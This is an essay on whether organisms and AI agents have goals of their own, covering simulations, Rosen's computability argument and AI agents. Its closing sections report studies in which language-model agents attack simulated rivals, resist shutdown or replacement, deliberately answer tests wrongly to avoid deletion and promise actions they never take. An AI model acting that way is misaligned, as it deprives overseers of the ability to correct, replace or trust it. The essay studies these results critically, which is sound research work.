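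The main theories of goals disagree about these animats. On the selected-effects account, the function of both controllers is to catch small blocks, at least if simulated selection counts as selection. On the organisational account, neither controller has a goal of its own. The elements with feedback influence each other's on-off states, but they do not build or repair each other, and the blocks that the experimenters call food do not nourish the animats. Albantakis says that even the animats with feedback are far from having intrinsic goals. She thinks such goals require being a unit, but also much more.

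Feedback seemed to help in practice. When the task was harder and required more memory, the animats evolved controllers with higher values of Φ. Albantakis suggests that feedback lets a controller do more with fewer elements. In principle, though, a large enough controller without feedback could do any of these tasks, so we can't tell from an animat's behaviour alone whether its controller has feedback.

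### What the modeller puts in

All these models depend on choices made by the people who built them. This doesn't make them worthless, because people who choose the rules often don't know what will follow from them. Egbert and colleagues' simulation establishes that a metabolism can steer a bacterium without any sensors, since it gives a working example. It can't establish that real bacteria steer in this way, which takes experiments on bacteria. (Whether a simulated metabolism is itself a real one is a separate question.)

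A modeller trying to show where norms come from risks putting the norm in at the start. In *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, Beer and Di Paolo (2023) examine this problem for precariousness, distinguishing systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility. They argue that the three differ in which features of a system the model fixes from the outset and which emerge as it runs. Only features that emerge can fall apart when nothing maintains them. The hungry cell's reserve can run out, but the rule that it spends one unit per step can't wear out, so the model can't show how a cell maintains its own way of using energy.

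Their example is a glider in the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of squares that are either on or off. At each step, an "on" square stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and otherwise turns off. An "off" square turns on if exactly three neighbours are on. A glider is a group of five "on" squares that re-forms one square further along a diagonal every four steps. Conway's rules cover only individual squares, so a glider exists only while its squares keep producing the right pattern. Certain patterns of "on" squares nearby can destroy it, while the grid and the rules remain.

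Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, worked out which surroundings a glider can survive. They started from 352 small processes, each of which turns a square on, turns it off or leaves it unchanged, and traced how the result of each process makes others possible. All but 32 form a closed network. From this network, they derived every arrangement of nearby squares that lets a glider last for another step. They calculated that only about one in 800 of the possible arrangements allow this. They believe this is the first time anyone has derived such limits from a system's own organisation instead of imposing them from outside.

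The glider is therefore a better example than the hungry cell of a limit that nobody stipulated. But this is not enough to show that it has an intrinsic goal. The processes in the closed network make one another possible, but they are governed by the rules of the game, which the glider does nothing to produce or maintain. In this respect it is more like the water cycle than a living cell. A glider also cannot respond to danger, since it follows the same rules whether or not the next step will destroy it.

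### Tests for real organisms

López-Díaz and Gershenson want claims about agency to be refutable by experiment. They distinguish autonomy and agency, which for them requires anticipation, from goal-directedness and open-endedness, which writers often confuse with them. Goal-directedness is a system's tendency to maintain the conditions for its survival. Open-endedness is its ability to change the terms on which it survives, for example by developing new ways of sensing and acting. A system can have some of these properties without the others, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the rest.

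One proposed, provisional list of signs that researchers could look for includes "semantic closure", in which a system's symbols help build the machinery that interprets them. For example, genes specify proteins that a cell needs to read genes. The list also includes anticipatory adjustment, changes in what the surroundings offer the system, and learning that can be corrected by its effects on survival.

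The hungry cell suggests a way to test for anticipation. A researcher could give cells the same reserve, vary their distance from food, and provide an early cue to that distance. If the cells reliably set out sooner when the food was further away, but not when the cue was misleading or absent, that would be evidence that they were acting on a forecast. If they set out whenever their reserve fell to a fixed level, they would only be reacting to hunger.

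A second experiment could test whether a cell's metabolism influences its behaviour by changing only the metabolism, for example by blocking the cell's use of one food, and keeping the surroundings the same. Barandiaran and Egbert's simulated swimmers would keep moving towards that food, because they respond only to how much of it there is. Egbert and colleagues' bacteria would leave. *A. brasilense* would leave too, judging by the experiments on its attraction to food.

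## Does the argument show that organisms cannot be computed?

Jaeger and colleagues also argue from their account of organisms that no algorithm (a procedure that follows explicit rules, such as a computer program) can completely capture a living thing. They conclude that agency and cognition are not kinds of computation. They accept that a program can approximate an organism and imitate much of what it does, but they think every program will leave out some of what the organism could do or could evolve into.

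The claim that organisms cannot be computed is much stronger than the claim that they have goals of their own, and either could be true without the other. Even if a computer could predict everything a bacterium will do for the rest of its life, the bacterium would still make its own enzymes and would die if it stopped. If those facts give it a goal, it has that goal whether or not its behaviour can be predicted. Matteo Mossio, for example, argued with Bich that organisms have intrinsic goals, and in an earlier paper he argued that a computer can simulate the circular organisation on which such goals are supposed to rest.

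Conversely, something could be impossible to compute and still have no goals. If radioactive decay is truly random, no program can predict exactly when a lump of radium will next emit a particle, but radium has no goals.

It also matters whether "computing" an organism means predicting what it will do or making another one. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, repeat the philosopher John Searle's point that a computer model of a storm doesn't make anyone wet. Similarly, a perfect simulation of a bacterium might digest no sugar and have nothing at stake. But Jaeger and colleagues need to show that a perfect simulation is impossible, and they have two ways to argue this.

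### Rosen's circle

The first argument that organisms cannot be computed comes from Rosen, who held that a cell's components make one another in a closed circle. In his 1991 book *Life Itself*, he offered a proof that no computer can completely simulate such a system.

Rosen argued, roughly, that a computer can simulate a system only if the system can be split into separate parts, each with its own states. In a cell, an enzyme is both a product of the cell and a maker of other things, so we would have to list it twice, once as product and once as maker. The maker then needs its own maker, which we would also have to list twice, and so on forever. Rosen concluded that no finite program could contain the whole circle. *Closing the Loop* (2024) traces his reasoning to the idea that step-by-step models of computation cannot capture self-reference.

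Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, reply by constructing a solution to Rosen's equations. They use the lambda calculus, a notation for functions that the logician Alonzo Church invented in the 1930s. It can express everything that a computer can calculate. It also lets a function act on any other function, or even on itself, so the same expression can be a maker in one place and a product in another. In ordinary notation, their version of Rosen's circle is:

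f(A) = B

Φ(B) = f

B(f) = Φ

Here the metabolism f turns raw materials A into products B, Φ repairs f, and B also acts as a function that remakes Φ. If we use the first and third equations to replace B and Φ in the second, we get:

f = ((f(A))(f))(f(A))

Now f appears on both sides, which looks like the start of Rosen's regress. But call the right-hand side G(f), so that the task is to find an f for which f = G(f). Define a function W that turns any x into G(x(x)), and then apply W to itself:

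W(x) = G(x(x))

W(W) = G(W(W))

So W(W) is an f of the required kind, and B and Φ follow from it. The definition is finite, and a programmer could type it into a computer. Mossio and colleagues describe the result as a program that writes a second program, which writes a third, which writes the first. They add that such circularity is ordinary in programming.

One difficulty is that the program never finishes, because the computer must work out another copy of f before it can work out f. Rosen had required a simulation to halt. Mossio and colleagues answer that the theory of computation has to include programs that run for ever. That seems fair, since nobody expects a simulated cell to reach a final answer. But a useful simulation would produce some results as it runs, and this f never produces any.

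There is a simpler solution without that defect. Let k be a function that returns itself for any input. If f, B and Φ are all k, then all three equations hold, and a programmer can write k in a line or two. This solution is biologically absurd, because metabolism and repair are the same function and the raw materials make no difference, but it shows that the equations impose few constraints. Mossio and colleagues present their own solution only as proof that computable solutions exist, and leave it to others to find ones that resemble a cell. *Simulating a Model of Metabolic Closure* (2013) describes one attempt to implement a simple system of Rosen's type.

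They also concede to Rosen that a computer can represent a closed system, but running the program does not make the computer closed. Rosen distinguished simulating a system from modelling it, and a model in his strict sense must have the same pattern of causes as the original. In a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, a single reading head carries out every step, and no program makes the head. This is a real difference between computers and cells, but it doesn't limit what computers can calculate about cells.

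### The dispute over Rosen's proof

The mathematical biologist A. H. Louie and others have defended Rosen by arguing that his circle is impredicative. A definition is impredicative if it picks something out by referring to a collection that includes it, as "the tallest person in the room" does. Mossio and colleagues reply that Rosen's equations define three things in terms of one another without referring to any such collection. They also point out that impredicative definitions can be computable. The logician Jean-Yves Girard's System F allows them, and it helped computer scientists design programming languages. Chemero and Turvey, who had argued that impredicativity rules out computation, later accepted that it does not necessarily do so.

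The computer scientists Dominique Chu and Weng Kin Ho attacked the proof itself. They explain in *A Category Theoretical Argument against the Possibility of Artificial Life* that it depends on two ways of describing a system. An analytic model lists measurable properties of the whole, such as a car's speed and how much fuel it has. A synthetic model starts with separate components and combines them. Rosen held that the two coincide for any system that a computer can fully simulate, but differ for organisms.

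Chu and Ho applied this to the simplest machine in Rosen's book. Rosen assumed that each function of a machine belongs to an identifiable part. He also held that computers can simulate all machines, which by his own reasoning means that a list of a machine's possible states describes it completely. Chu and Ho argue that such a description cannot include functions that belong to particular parts. If so, Rosen's concept of a machine is inconsistent, and he can't use it to show that organisms are not machines.

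Louie declared Chu and Ho's argument "null and void". He objected that no example can refute a theorem Rosen had proved, that they had misdefined one of Rosen's terms, and that they had miscopied a diagram. In *The Localization Hypothesis and Machines* (2007), Chu and Ho answer that a genuine counterexample would show that the proof contained a mistake, and that in any case they had only examined Rosen's own example. They say that their argument needs only the half of the definition that Louie accepts, and that it never uses the details of the diagram. These answers seem good, though Chu and Ho admit that their criticism isn't a formal proof either.

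The lambda calculus reply doesn't depend on which side of this exchange was right. If Rosen's theorem means that his equations have no computable solution, it is false, because Mossio and colleagues wrote one down. If it means that no computer has a cell's pattern of causes, it may be true, but it doesn't prevent a computer from working out what a cell will do. Even a sound theorem would apply only to things that fit Rosen's model. *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017) argues that the last link in his circle is an added assumption about living things, not a consequence of the rest of the model as Rosen thought.

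### A simulation that starts with all its parts

Jaeger and colleagues also rely on Hofmeyr's starting problem, which is that no component of a cell can begin work until the others are there. Hofmeyr chose the name to contrast with Alan Turing's halting problem, the task of telling for every program whether it will ever stop. Turing proved that no program can do this. The starting problem is of a different kind, because it limits the conditions from which a process can begin.

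In a simple simulation, a tenth of a cell's ribosomes and a tenth of its enzymes decay every minute. With R ribosomes and E enzymes, the cell makes R × E ÷ 1,000 new ones of each per minute. If it starts with 100 of each, it loses 10 and makes 10, so the numbers stay the same. If it starts with 100 ribosomes and no enzymes, it makes nothing and the ribosomes gradually disappear. A computer can calculate both cases because it works out the next minute's numbers from the present ones. To simulate a cell that maintains itself, it only has to start with both components, as a new cell does.

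Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, objects that Rosen's argument treats living systems as if time and material made no difference to them. Including time removes much of the paradox. López-Díaz and Gershenson spread the circle out over time and redescribe it as a type of Bayesian network, a standard tool for calculating how probable later states are given earlier ones. They add that the probabilities in their network change with the cell's context, materials and history.

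Jaeger and colleagues would say that the simulated ribosomes and enzymes only change one another's numbers, whereas real components build one another and can come to do new things. The rule R × E ÷ 1,000 never changes in the simulation, but a mutation in a real cell might produce an enzyme that digests a new food. They conclude that nobody can list in advance everything organisms might come to do.

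They are probably right about the list, but a simulation doesn't need one. A program that tracked a cell's molecules would need rules for how molecules behave, and the new enzyme's effects would follow from those rules. Nobody can currently build such a program for a whole cell. Whether it is possible in principle depends on whether computers can calculate physical processes accurately enough. Mossio and colleagues suspect that life may turn out to be uncomputable for reasons unrelated to Rosen's circle. In chaotic processes, for example, tiny rounding errors grow until the simulation follows a different path from the real system. They say there is no formal argument for this yet. Such an argument would also apply to the weather, so it wouldn't set organisms apart.

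### Deciding what matters

The second route starts from the problem of relevance. If a woman is locked out of her house, the open bathroom window and the neighbour with a spare key matter, but the number of bricks in the wall and countless other facts don't. A computer could search for the best way in if someone gave it a list of options and a way of comparing them. Jaeger and colleagues call a setting where these are supplied a "small world", a term from the statistician Leonard Savage. Organisms live in a large world, where nobody has listed the options for them.

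If a program tries to draw up the list itself through another search for the best answer, it needs a second list, of possible lists, and then a third. Rules of thumb don't seem to help, because the program would first have to recognise that a situation is the sort to which a rule applies. And the things that matter in different situations have no common property for a program to look for. Organisms do pick out what matters, so Jaeger and colleagues infer that organisms don't do it by computation.

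The regress is real, but it would stop organisms too if they had to choose every list from a previous one. A bacterium avoids it because it never chooses a list. It has receptors for certain chemicals and ignores everything else, an arrangement that Jaeger and colleagues themselves attribute to natural selection. A program can likewise begin with built-in sensitivities. The regress rules out only a system that justifies every choice of what to attend to by a further calculation. An algorithm only has to follow its rules, and a very simple program could follow the rule "keep swimming while the sugar increases".

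Jaeger and colleagues think that in more flexible organisms, relevance emerges from competition among strategies, much as adaptations emerge from natural selection. But programs can also try out rival strategies and keep the ones that work, as the program that evolved Albantakis's animats did. One could reply that a programmer chose the standard for what works, whereas an organism's standard comes from its own survival. That difference may well be important, but it concerns where the standard comes from. The argument from relevance therefore depends on the claim about goals, and gives no separate reason to think that organisms cannot be computed.

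### The comparison with Gödel

Jaeger and colleagues compare their conclusion to Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that is rich enough for arithmetic, and whose axioms a program could list, leaves some arithmetical statements neither provable nor disprovable. They ask why we should expect to formalise the living world if even mathematics cannot be completely formalised.

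The analogy with Gödel is reasonable, but it adds little evidence. Gödel had an exact definition of a formal system and an exact proof. There is no comparable definition of everything that might be relevant to an organism, so a similar proof would have nothing to apply to.

The theorem also limits long-term prediction rather than step-by-step simulation. A computer can work out every step of Conway's Game of Life from the simple rules for turning squares on and off, but no program can tell, for every pair of patterns, whether the first will ever turn into the second. Similarly, there might be no shortcut for predicting how organisms will evolve, even if a computer could, in principle, follow their evolution step by step.

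Jaeger and colleagues make a related slip when they say that evolution's unpredictability should be no surprise because we can't even predict all the theorems of a complex formal system. A program that runs forever can list every theorem of such a system, but it can't always decide whether a given statement will eventually appear on the list.

### What AI agents can now do

The argument from relevance also seems to imply a prediction about computers. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), Jaeger lists seven abilities that make up general intelligence. He accepts that algorithms can reason, solve problems and learn, at least in some ways. He says that they cannot deal with ambiguous and ill-defined situations, create new ways of representing what they know, use common sense or set their own goals. At the time, he saw no realistic prospect of this changing soon.

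One relevant test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to discover both the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation published *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve all the games and the leading AI models scored less than 1%. Models have since become much better at such games.

AI agents have also become much better at long projects. The evaluator METR measures tasks by how long a skilled person would need to complete them, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was about an hour in March 2025 and has risen steeply since. METR's tasks have checkable answers, so they are better defined than much real work.

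This progress counts against the claim that algorithms can't cope with unfamiliar or loosely specified problems. A defender of the claim can reply that people still supplied much of the framing. Game designers decided which moves were possible and what counted as winning, and models learn from text in which people had already picked out what was worth mentioning. But people also learn what matters from one another, and a model that works out the aim of a new game has done some of the framing that Jaeger and colleagues say algorithms can't do.

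Jaeger could reply that this is still mimicry, since he allows that algorithms may outdo people at particular tasks. But if no performance, however good, could count as more than mimicry, then the argument gives no reason to expect AI to fail at anything. It becomes a claim about what underlies the performance, which test scores can't settle.

Test scores are also no evidence about whether a computer could simulate a cell, because an agent that plays a game or writes software isn't simulating one. A model's score on a new game therefore neither supports nor refutes Rosen's theorem. It also doesn't show whether an agent that has discovered the game's aim has acquired a goal of its own.

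## Do present AI systems have goals of their own?

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to translate its billing program into a new programming language. The agent works for four days without supervision. It divides the job into sixty pieces, translates each one, and runs the old and new programs to compare their bills. On the second day, though nobody told it to look for leap-day errors, it notices that customers who joined on 29 February get the wrong bill. It traces the error to a choice it made on the first morning, redoes the affected pieces and changes its plan for the rest. On the third day the disk is nearly full, so it deletes some old test files to make room, again without being told to.

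The core of such an agent is a language model, which has learned from enormous amounts of text how to continue any text it receives. Training sets billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model does this. An ordinary program carries out the commands that the model writes, such as running a test, and adds the results to the text that the model reads next. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) compares a language model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to tell him what he is doing. The weights stay the same while the agent works, so it has to record whatever it finds out about the billing program in its notes.

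Whether this agent seems to have goals depends a good deal on whether we examine its structure or its behaviour. Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, distinguishes two approaches to agency. An architectural approach looks for the internal structure that acting requires, as a physiologist would. A behavioural approach asks whether a system's behaviour makes sense only if we treat it as acting, as a field biologist might ask about an unknown species. It is hard to describe the billing agent's four days without mentioning what it was trying to do, but its internal structure contains nothing like a metabolism.

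### Tracing every target back to a person

In his paper on "algorithmic mimicry", Jaeger accepts that algorithms can have purposes and can even choose between tasks without human direction. But he argues that they always act on somebody else's behalf, and so only imitate agency. His reasoning is roughly this:

1. An algorithm needs instructions, data, a measure of success and a computer to run on.
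2. People supply all of these, although sometimes very indirectly.
3. Any target that the algorithm pursues therefore comes ultimately from people.
4. A target that comes from outside a system is not the system's own.

The billing agent fits the first three steps well. It decided to fix the leap-day bills only because the new bills had to match the old ones, and they had to match because the company wanted them to. Jaeger applies the same reasoning to a language model with no assigned job, since its developers still gave it the target of completing phrases.

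Step 4 is much harder to defend, because organisms didn't choose their targets either. Natural selection gave the bacterium its attraction to sugar. Jaeger could reply that natural selection has no purposes, so nobody imposed sugar on the bacterium. But people do sometimes impose goals on animals. Shepherds bred border collies to herd, and a collie that has never seen a sheep may try to round up children in a park. Its urge to herd seems to be its own, even though shepherds had their own reasons for selecting it.

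Jaeger's expectations also count against step 4. He predicts that if anyone ever creates general intelligence, it will come out of a biological laboratory, and he regards setting one's own goals as part of general intelligence. So he must think that something people had made, presumably for their own purposes, could still have its own goals. A goal also doesn't become the system's own just because it has no outside origin, and the thermostat with the random chip is an example of this.

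*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) defines autonomy without regard to where an agent's goals came from. Ferreira calls an agent autonomous if nobody holds a mandate over it, meaning an authorisation to act on their behalf that they can withdraw. The agent may have come up with its goals itself or received them from someone who then gave up control. This definition is unrelated to autonomy in the sense of self-production and upkeep. The billing agent isn't autonomous by Ferreira's definition, because the company can call off the job. A program that learns a game by playing against itself is autonomous, according to Ferreira, even though its owner can switch it off.

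Ferreira's definition helps determine who is responsible for what an agent does, but not whether the agent's goals come from within. If the company closed down on the third day and nobody took over its authority, the billing agent would become autonomous under this definition, although nothing in it had changed. Conversely, an employee plainly has goals of her own, even though she works under a mandate that her employer can withdraw.

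Jaeger has a better argument, based on the way organisms manufacture themselves. If that is what gives them a goal, then whether the billing agent has one depends on how it is organised now, not on who started it.

### What the agent does not make

Barandiaran and Almendros test language models against three conditions for agency that Barandiaran developed earlier with Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde. An agent must be an individual that produces or at least sustains itself. Its norms must come from this self-maintenance. It must also be the main source of its interactions with its environment, unlike a hospital patient being cared for by a nurse. They conclude that language models fail the first two conditions and partly fail the third.

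The billing agent most clearly fails on individuality. Factories made its chips, a power station supplies its electricity, technicians replace its broken disks, and a training process fixed its weights before it started. Its four days of work contributed to none of these. It did free disk space that it needed to keep working, much as a flame melts the wax it needs to keep burning. But if the disk had filled up, the work would have stopped while the weights, chips and notes stayed as they were. The company could have restarted the agent a month later, whereas a cell that stops working for a month has usually fallen apart.

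Even if the agent's work earns the money that pays for its electricity, this doesn't show that the agent has goals of its own. A chef's knife also helps to earn the money that pays for its sharpening, but we wouldn't say that the knife wants to stay sharp. At most, this makes the restaurant, including its staff, a system that maintains itself.

Barandiaran and Almendros also find it hard to say what "the system" is. It might be the text passing through the model, the weights that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is processing. The billing agent is even harder to identify, because the company could run a hundred copies of it from the same weights. If the agent's goal were to continue existing, we would need to know which of these things was supposed to continue.

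Their case that language models lack norms is more mixed. They are right that training adjusts the weights to reduce a measure of error, called a loss function, which developers choose, but this is another point about origins. They also say that ChatGPT does not notice its own mistakes unless someone prompts it to look. This evidence is out of date, since the billing agent found the leap-day error without anyone asking. A critic could say that the test results prompted it, but a bacterium also needs its receptors to register that the sugar is running out. The stronger reason to deny that the agent has norms of its own is that nothing happens to it if the bills are wrong, just as nothing happens to a thermostat in a cold room.

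The billing agent is to a fair degree the source of its own behaviour, because a single instruction led to four days of varied work. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a language model to something that rolls downhill from its prompt, but add that memory, planning and tools let it partly reshape the hill. They describe its output as "purpose-structured", because the model learned from text full of people's purposes, and "purpose-bounded", because further training keeps the output within limits that people find sensible.

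On one view, an agent doesn't need a metabolism to have goals of its own, because a network of habits can also sustain itself and give rise to norms. The closest equivalent in a language-model agent is probably its notes. The agent reads them, acts on them and writes new ones, so an aim may last for days because the agent keeps copying it out. But this isn't enough to make the aim the agent's own, since panic attacks also sustain themselves and aren't goals of the people who have them.

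### What training selects for

The selected-effects account explains functions by their history of selection, so it doesn't require an agent to maintain itself. Some of its defenders think that learning can create functions in the same way as natural selection. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains how this might apply to language models. Weights that predict text well tend to survive training, much as traits that help animals to reproduce tend to spread. The main difference is that mutations are random, whereas training changes the weights in whatever direction reduces the error. But the trained weights still have their values because those values help to predict text.

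A function is not yet a goal, since a heart has a function but doesn't pursue anything. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, tries to identify the kind of training that produces goals. He compares two programs:

- AlexNet learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. After each picture, the training process gave it the correct label and adjusted its weights. Its answer had no effect on which picture came next.
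- DQN learned to play Atari video games. Nobody told it the correct move. It received only the score and the next screen, which depended partly on its last move.

DQN therefore had to learn that some moves are worth making only because of what they lead to. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each move it corrects the estimate by a fraction of this error:

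R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward just received, Q(s′, a′) is the program's estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that picking up a key scores 0, opening a door with it scores 10, and γ is 0.9. Once the program has learned that opening the door is worth 10, the error for picking up the key is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so its estimate for the key rises. Eventually it picks up the key because this lets it open the door.

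Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value, and he thinks it is what gives a system goals. Training gives AlexNet only functions, but it gives DQN the goal of getting more reward over a whole game. He doesn't think a language model has goals if it has learned only to predict the next word, because its predictions during training never affect its next input.

Developers have since added more reinforcement learning, the kind of training DQN had. Barandiaran and Almendros describe methods that reward a language model for good steps in a chain of reasoning, or for chains that turn out better than others. If the billing agent's developers rewarded it for finishing long programming jobs, it probably passes Butlin's test. It would have learned to run comparisons because their results help it write correct code later. Its weights don't change during the four days, but Butlin holds that a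 system trained this way still has goals after the learning stops.

Butlin's account has the odd consequence that two models could translate a program in the same way and only one of them would have a goal. Developers often train a small model to copy the output of a larger one, a process called distillation. Suppose a small model learned in this way to do everything the billing agent does. Butlin discusses a similar case and says the copy is not an agent, because its own training was never sensitive to the effects of its actions. The lion without ancestors raises the same problem, and Butlin accepts the result, as Millikan did.

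So on an account based on selection, the billing agent can be said to have goals in much the same sense as a lion does. This account doesn't imply that the goals of either come from within. The agent's goal may also differ from what the company asked for. If its training rewarded programs that passed their tests, its goal may be to pass tests.

### Correcting its own plans

The billing agent would easily count as goal-directed under McShea and Babcock's field theory. It is persistent, because it returned to its course after the leap-day error, and plastic, because it could have started with any of the sixty pieces. The old program guides it throughout, since any bill that doesn't match shows the agent where it has gone wrong.

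In *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning*, Haidemariam (2026) uses the term "synthetic teleology" for an engineered capacity to generate and regulate goals through continuous self-evaluation. On this view, an AI agent sustains its purpose through a loop in which it observes its situation, compares that situation with its goals, revises the goals and acts. The purpose does not come from the designer's intentions, a history of selection or a fixed reward. Haidemariam suggests measuring how purposive a system is by properties such as how coherent its goals stay and how well it recovers from setbacks.

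The billing agent would score well on both, but these scores don't measure whether its standards are its own. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) separate that question from whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour. They think language models fail on both counts, because they rely on outside signals to judge their output. That seems too harsh on an agent that designs and runs its own tests, although the standard it tests against, that the new bills match the old ones, came from the company. Haidemariam's loop shows that agents evaluate and revise, but not that they have standards of their own.

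Haidemariam might answer that an agent can revise its standards too. Then something has to guide the revision, and we can ask the same question about that, as we did about a second controller that adjusts a thermostat's dial. The paper also describes agentic systems as self-maintaining, and borrows the word "autopoietic" from Maturana and Varela. But the billing agent maintains a plan, whereas Maturana and Varela's cells maintain the parts that do the maintaining.

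Other researchers still treat self-generated goals as something to be built. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, observes that people readily invent new objectives, whereas standard reinforcement learning gives an agent its objective from outside. He asks whether we could give artificial systems this human ability, and proposes a way to derive objectives from the agent itself.

### A struggle for energy

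If an AI agent had an intrinsic goal of the kind organisms have, that goal would be its own continued existence. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) looked for signs of this goal in a simulation based on Sugarscape, a 1990s model in which simple agents compete for food on a grid.

The grid had 30 × 30 squares. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, and gained 50 when it reached an energy source. An agent that ran out of energy "died", and the program removed it. Agents could also share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. At every step, the program gave a language model a description of an agent's surroundings and prompted it for the agent's next action. The prompt included these rules but no instruction to survive.

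In one experiment, two agents started next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere. The researchers then repeated it with one extra sentence, which told each agent that it was a player in a simulation game. In another experiment, they told an agent to fetch treasure from the north, either along a safe route or across poisoned ground that they said would soon kill it. The results were:

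| Model | Attacked its neighbour | Attacked when told it was a game | Obeyed on the safe route | Obeyed on the poisoned route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
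| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

Masumori and Ikegami call this the first empirical evidence of genuine survival instincts in such agents. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests only about six trials per model in each condition. The results also don't form the pattern one would expect from an instinct. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed its neighbour in half the trials but walked into the poison every time someone told it to, while GPT-4.1-mini never attacked but usually refused to cross the poison. The researchers also counted sideways steps at the edge of the poison as hesitation, although an agent that cared only about the treasure might also look for a way round.

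The extra sentence removed most of GPT-4o's aggression, so the aggression probably depended on what kind of story the model was continuing. Masumori and Ikegami think instead that the change shows the earlier attacks reflected a real survival instinct and not mere game-playing. But the agent's actual situation was the same with or without the sentence. When an agent died, the program stopped prompting the model for that agent's moves, and the model's weights were unaffected. A starving bacterium, by contrast, needs sugar however its situation is described.

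This fits the researchers' own explanation that human writing is full of reasoning about survival, which models learn to reproduce. Their instructions also mentioned dying and killing, although the researchers got similar results without the word "kill". They leave open whether the behaviour involves genuine goals or only sophisticated pattern matching.

A newer simulation, *The Energy Society* (2026), ties an agent's survival to a resource the model actually uses. Each token (a word or piece of a word) that an agent generates comes out of a limited budget, and the agent stops operating when the budget runs out, so thinking for longer brings that point closer. When the agents had to compete, some gave one another self-serving advice. But the experimenters set the budget, and the paper explicitly uses "survival" only as an analogy.

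### Protecting itself or protecting the work

More realistic tests give an agent a job and then a reason to expect that someone will switch it off. The most extensive so far is *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which ran 15 models through 142 scenarios, for a total of 6,944 episodes. In each scenario, a simulated person hands an agent a decision about the agent itself, such as whether to shut down, report its own mistake or pass its work to a replacement. Agents tried to prevent, delay or reverse the change in 26.4% of episodes, and in 70% of those the change didn't happen. The rate of attempts ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the scenarios deliberately put pressure on the agent, so these rates don't estimate how often agents do this in ordinary use.

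An agent can protect itself without valuing its own existence. Suppose the billing agent learns that its server will restart at midnight and wipe out its unfinished work. It might postpone the restart just so that it can finish the bills. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) explains this with Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity. A saw has to be hard if it is to cut, even though nobody wants the hardness for its own sake. Similarly, if people give an AI system a goal that takes a long time to achieve, the system has to stay switched on to achieve it.

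Zhang and colleagues cite a proof by Alexander Turner and others that most possible objectives favour avoiding shutdown, if shutdown cuts off every other outcome. Suppose shutting down leads to one outcome, while staying on lets the agent choose any of nine others. If we ranked the ten outcomes at random, shutdown would come top only one time in ten, so the agent would do better by staying on nine times in ten. People don't choose objectives at random, so the proof doesn't tell us how often real agents will resist shutdown. But it shows that an agent can resist without any special attachment to its own existence.

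Several of the experiments tested what the agents were protecting. A coding agent resisted in 10% of episodes when a user asked it to uninstall itself and delete its memory, and in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Agents also opposed a cost cut at least as often when it would remove an ordinary tool (64%) as when it would remove the agent itself (51%). In these cases, the agents seem to have been protecting the work or the people who relied on it.

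Other results are harder to explain this way. Agents taking a short knowledge test deliberately gave wrong answers in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, but in only 5% when the score had no such consequence. Giving wrong answers does not help an agent complete the test. When the researchers threatened agents with a restriction instead of permanent deletion, the share of all episodes in which agents resisted and cited their own fate fell from 10% to 3%, while the share in which they resisted and cited the task stayed at 12%.

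Imitation could account for this, since people have written a great many stories about machines that don't want to die. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) links risky behaviour under threat to a self-preservation characteristic of the model, which would be more lasting than a role picked up from its instructions. It suggests that researchers could detect and reduce this using a corresponding pattern in the model's internal activity. If so, some models have a fairly stable disposition to preserve themselves. It would be their own even though they got it from human text, just as the collie's disposition is its own even though it came from breeding.

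Even then, it wouldn't be an intrinsic goal on the organisational account, because an agent that cancels its own deletion helps itself continue to exist but, like the autopilot, isn't precarious. Someone who rejects that account might say that a stable disposition to avoid deletion is as much a goal as anything could be. Both sides can accept all the results, so the experiments can't be used to settle the disagreement.

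### Harm without intrinsic goals

Jaeger concludes that we should discuss the dangers of AI tools and not worry about true artificial agents, which he considers very unlikely. However, a system doesn't need to be a true agent in his sense to act against the people who use it. A homing torpedo can sink ships without having a goal of its own, while moss is harmless even though it presumably has an intrinsic goal if any organism does.

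An agent's behavior depends on its goal, its abilities and what it has access to, regardless of where the goal came from. An agent with an extrinsic goal may pursue it by harmful means, or may have learned a slightly different goal from the one its developers intended. Zhang and colleagues add that an agent only playing a character with a survival instinct can do real damage once it has tools. In 35% of the episodes in which their agents resisted, the agent promised to take the step its user needed but never took it.

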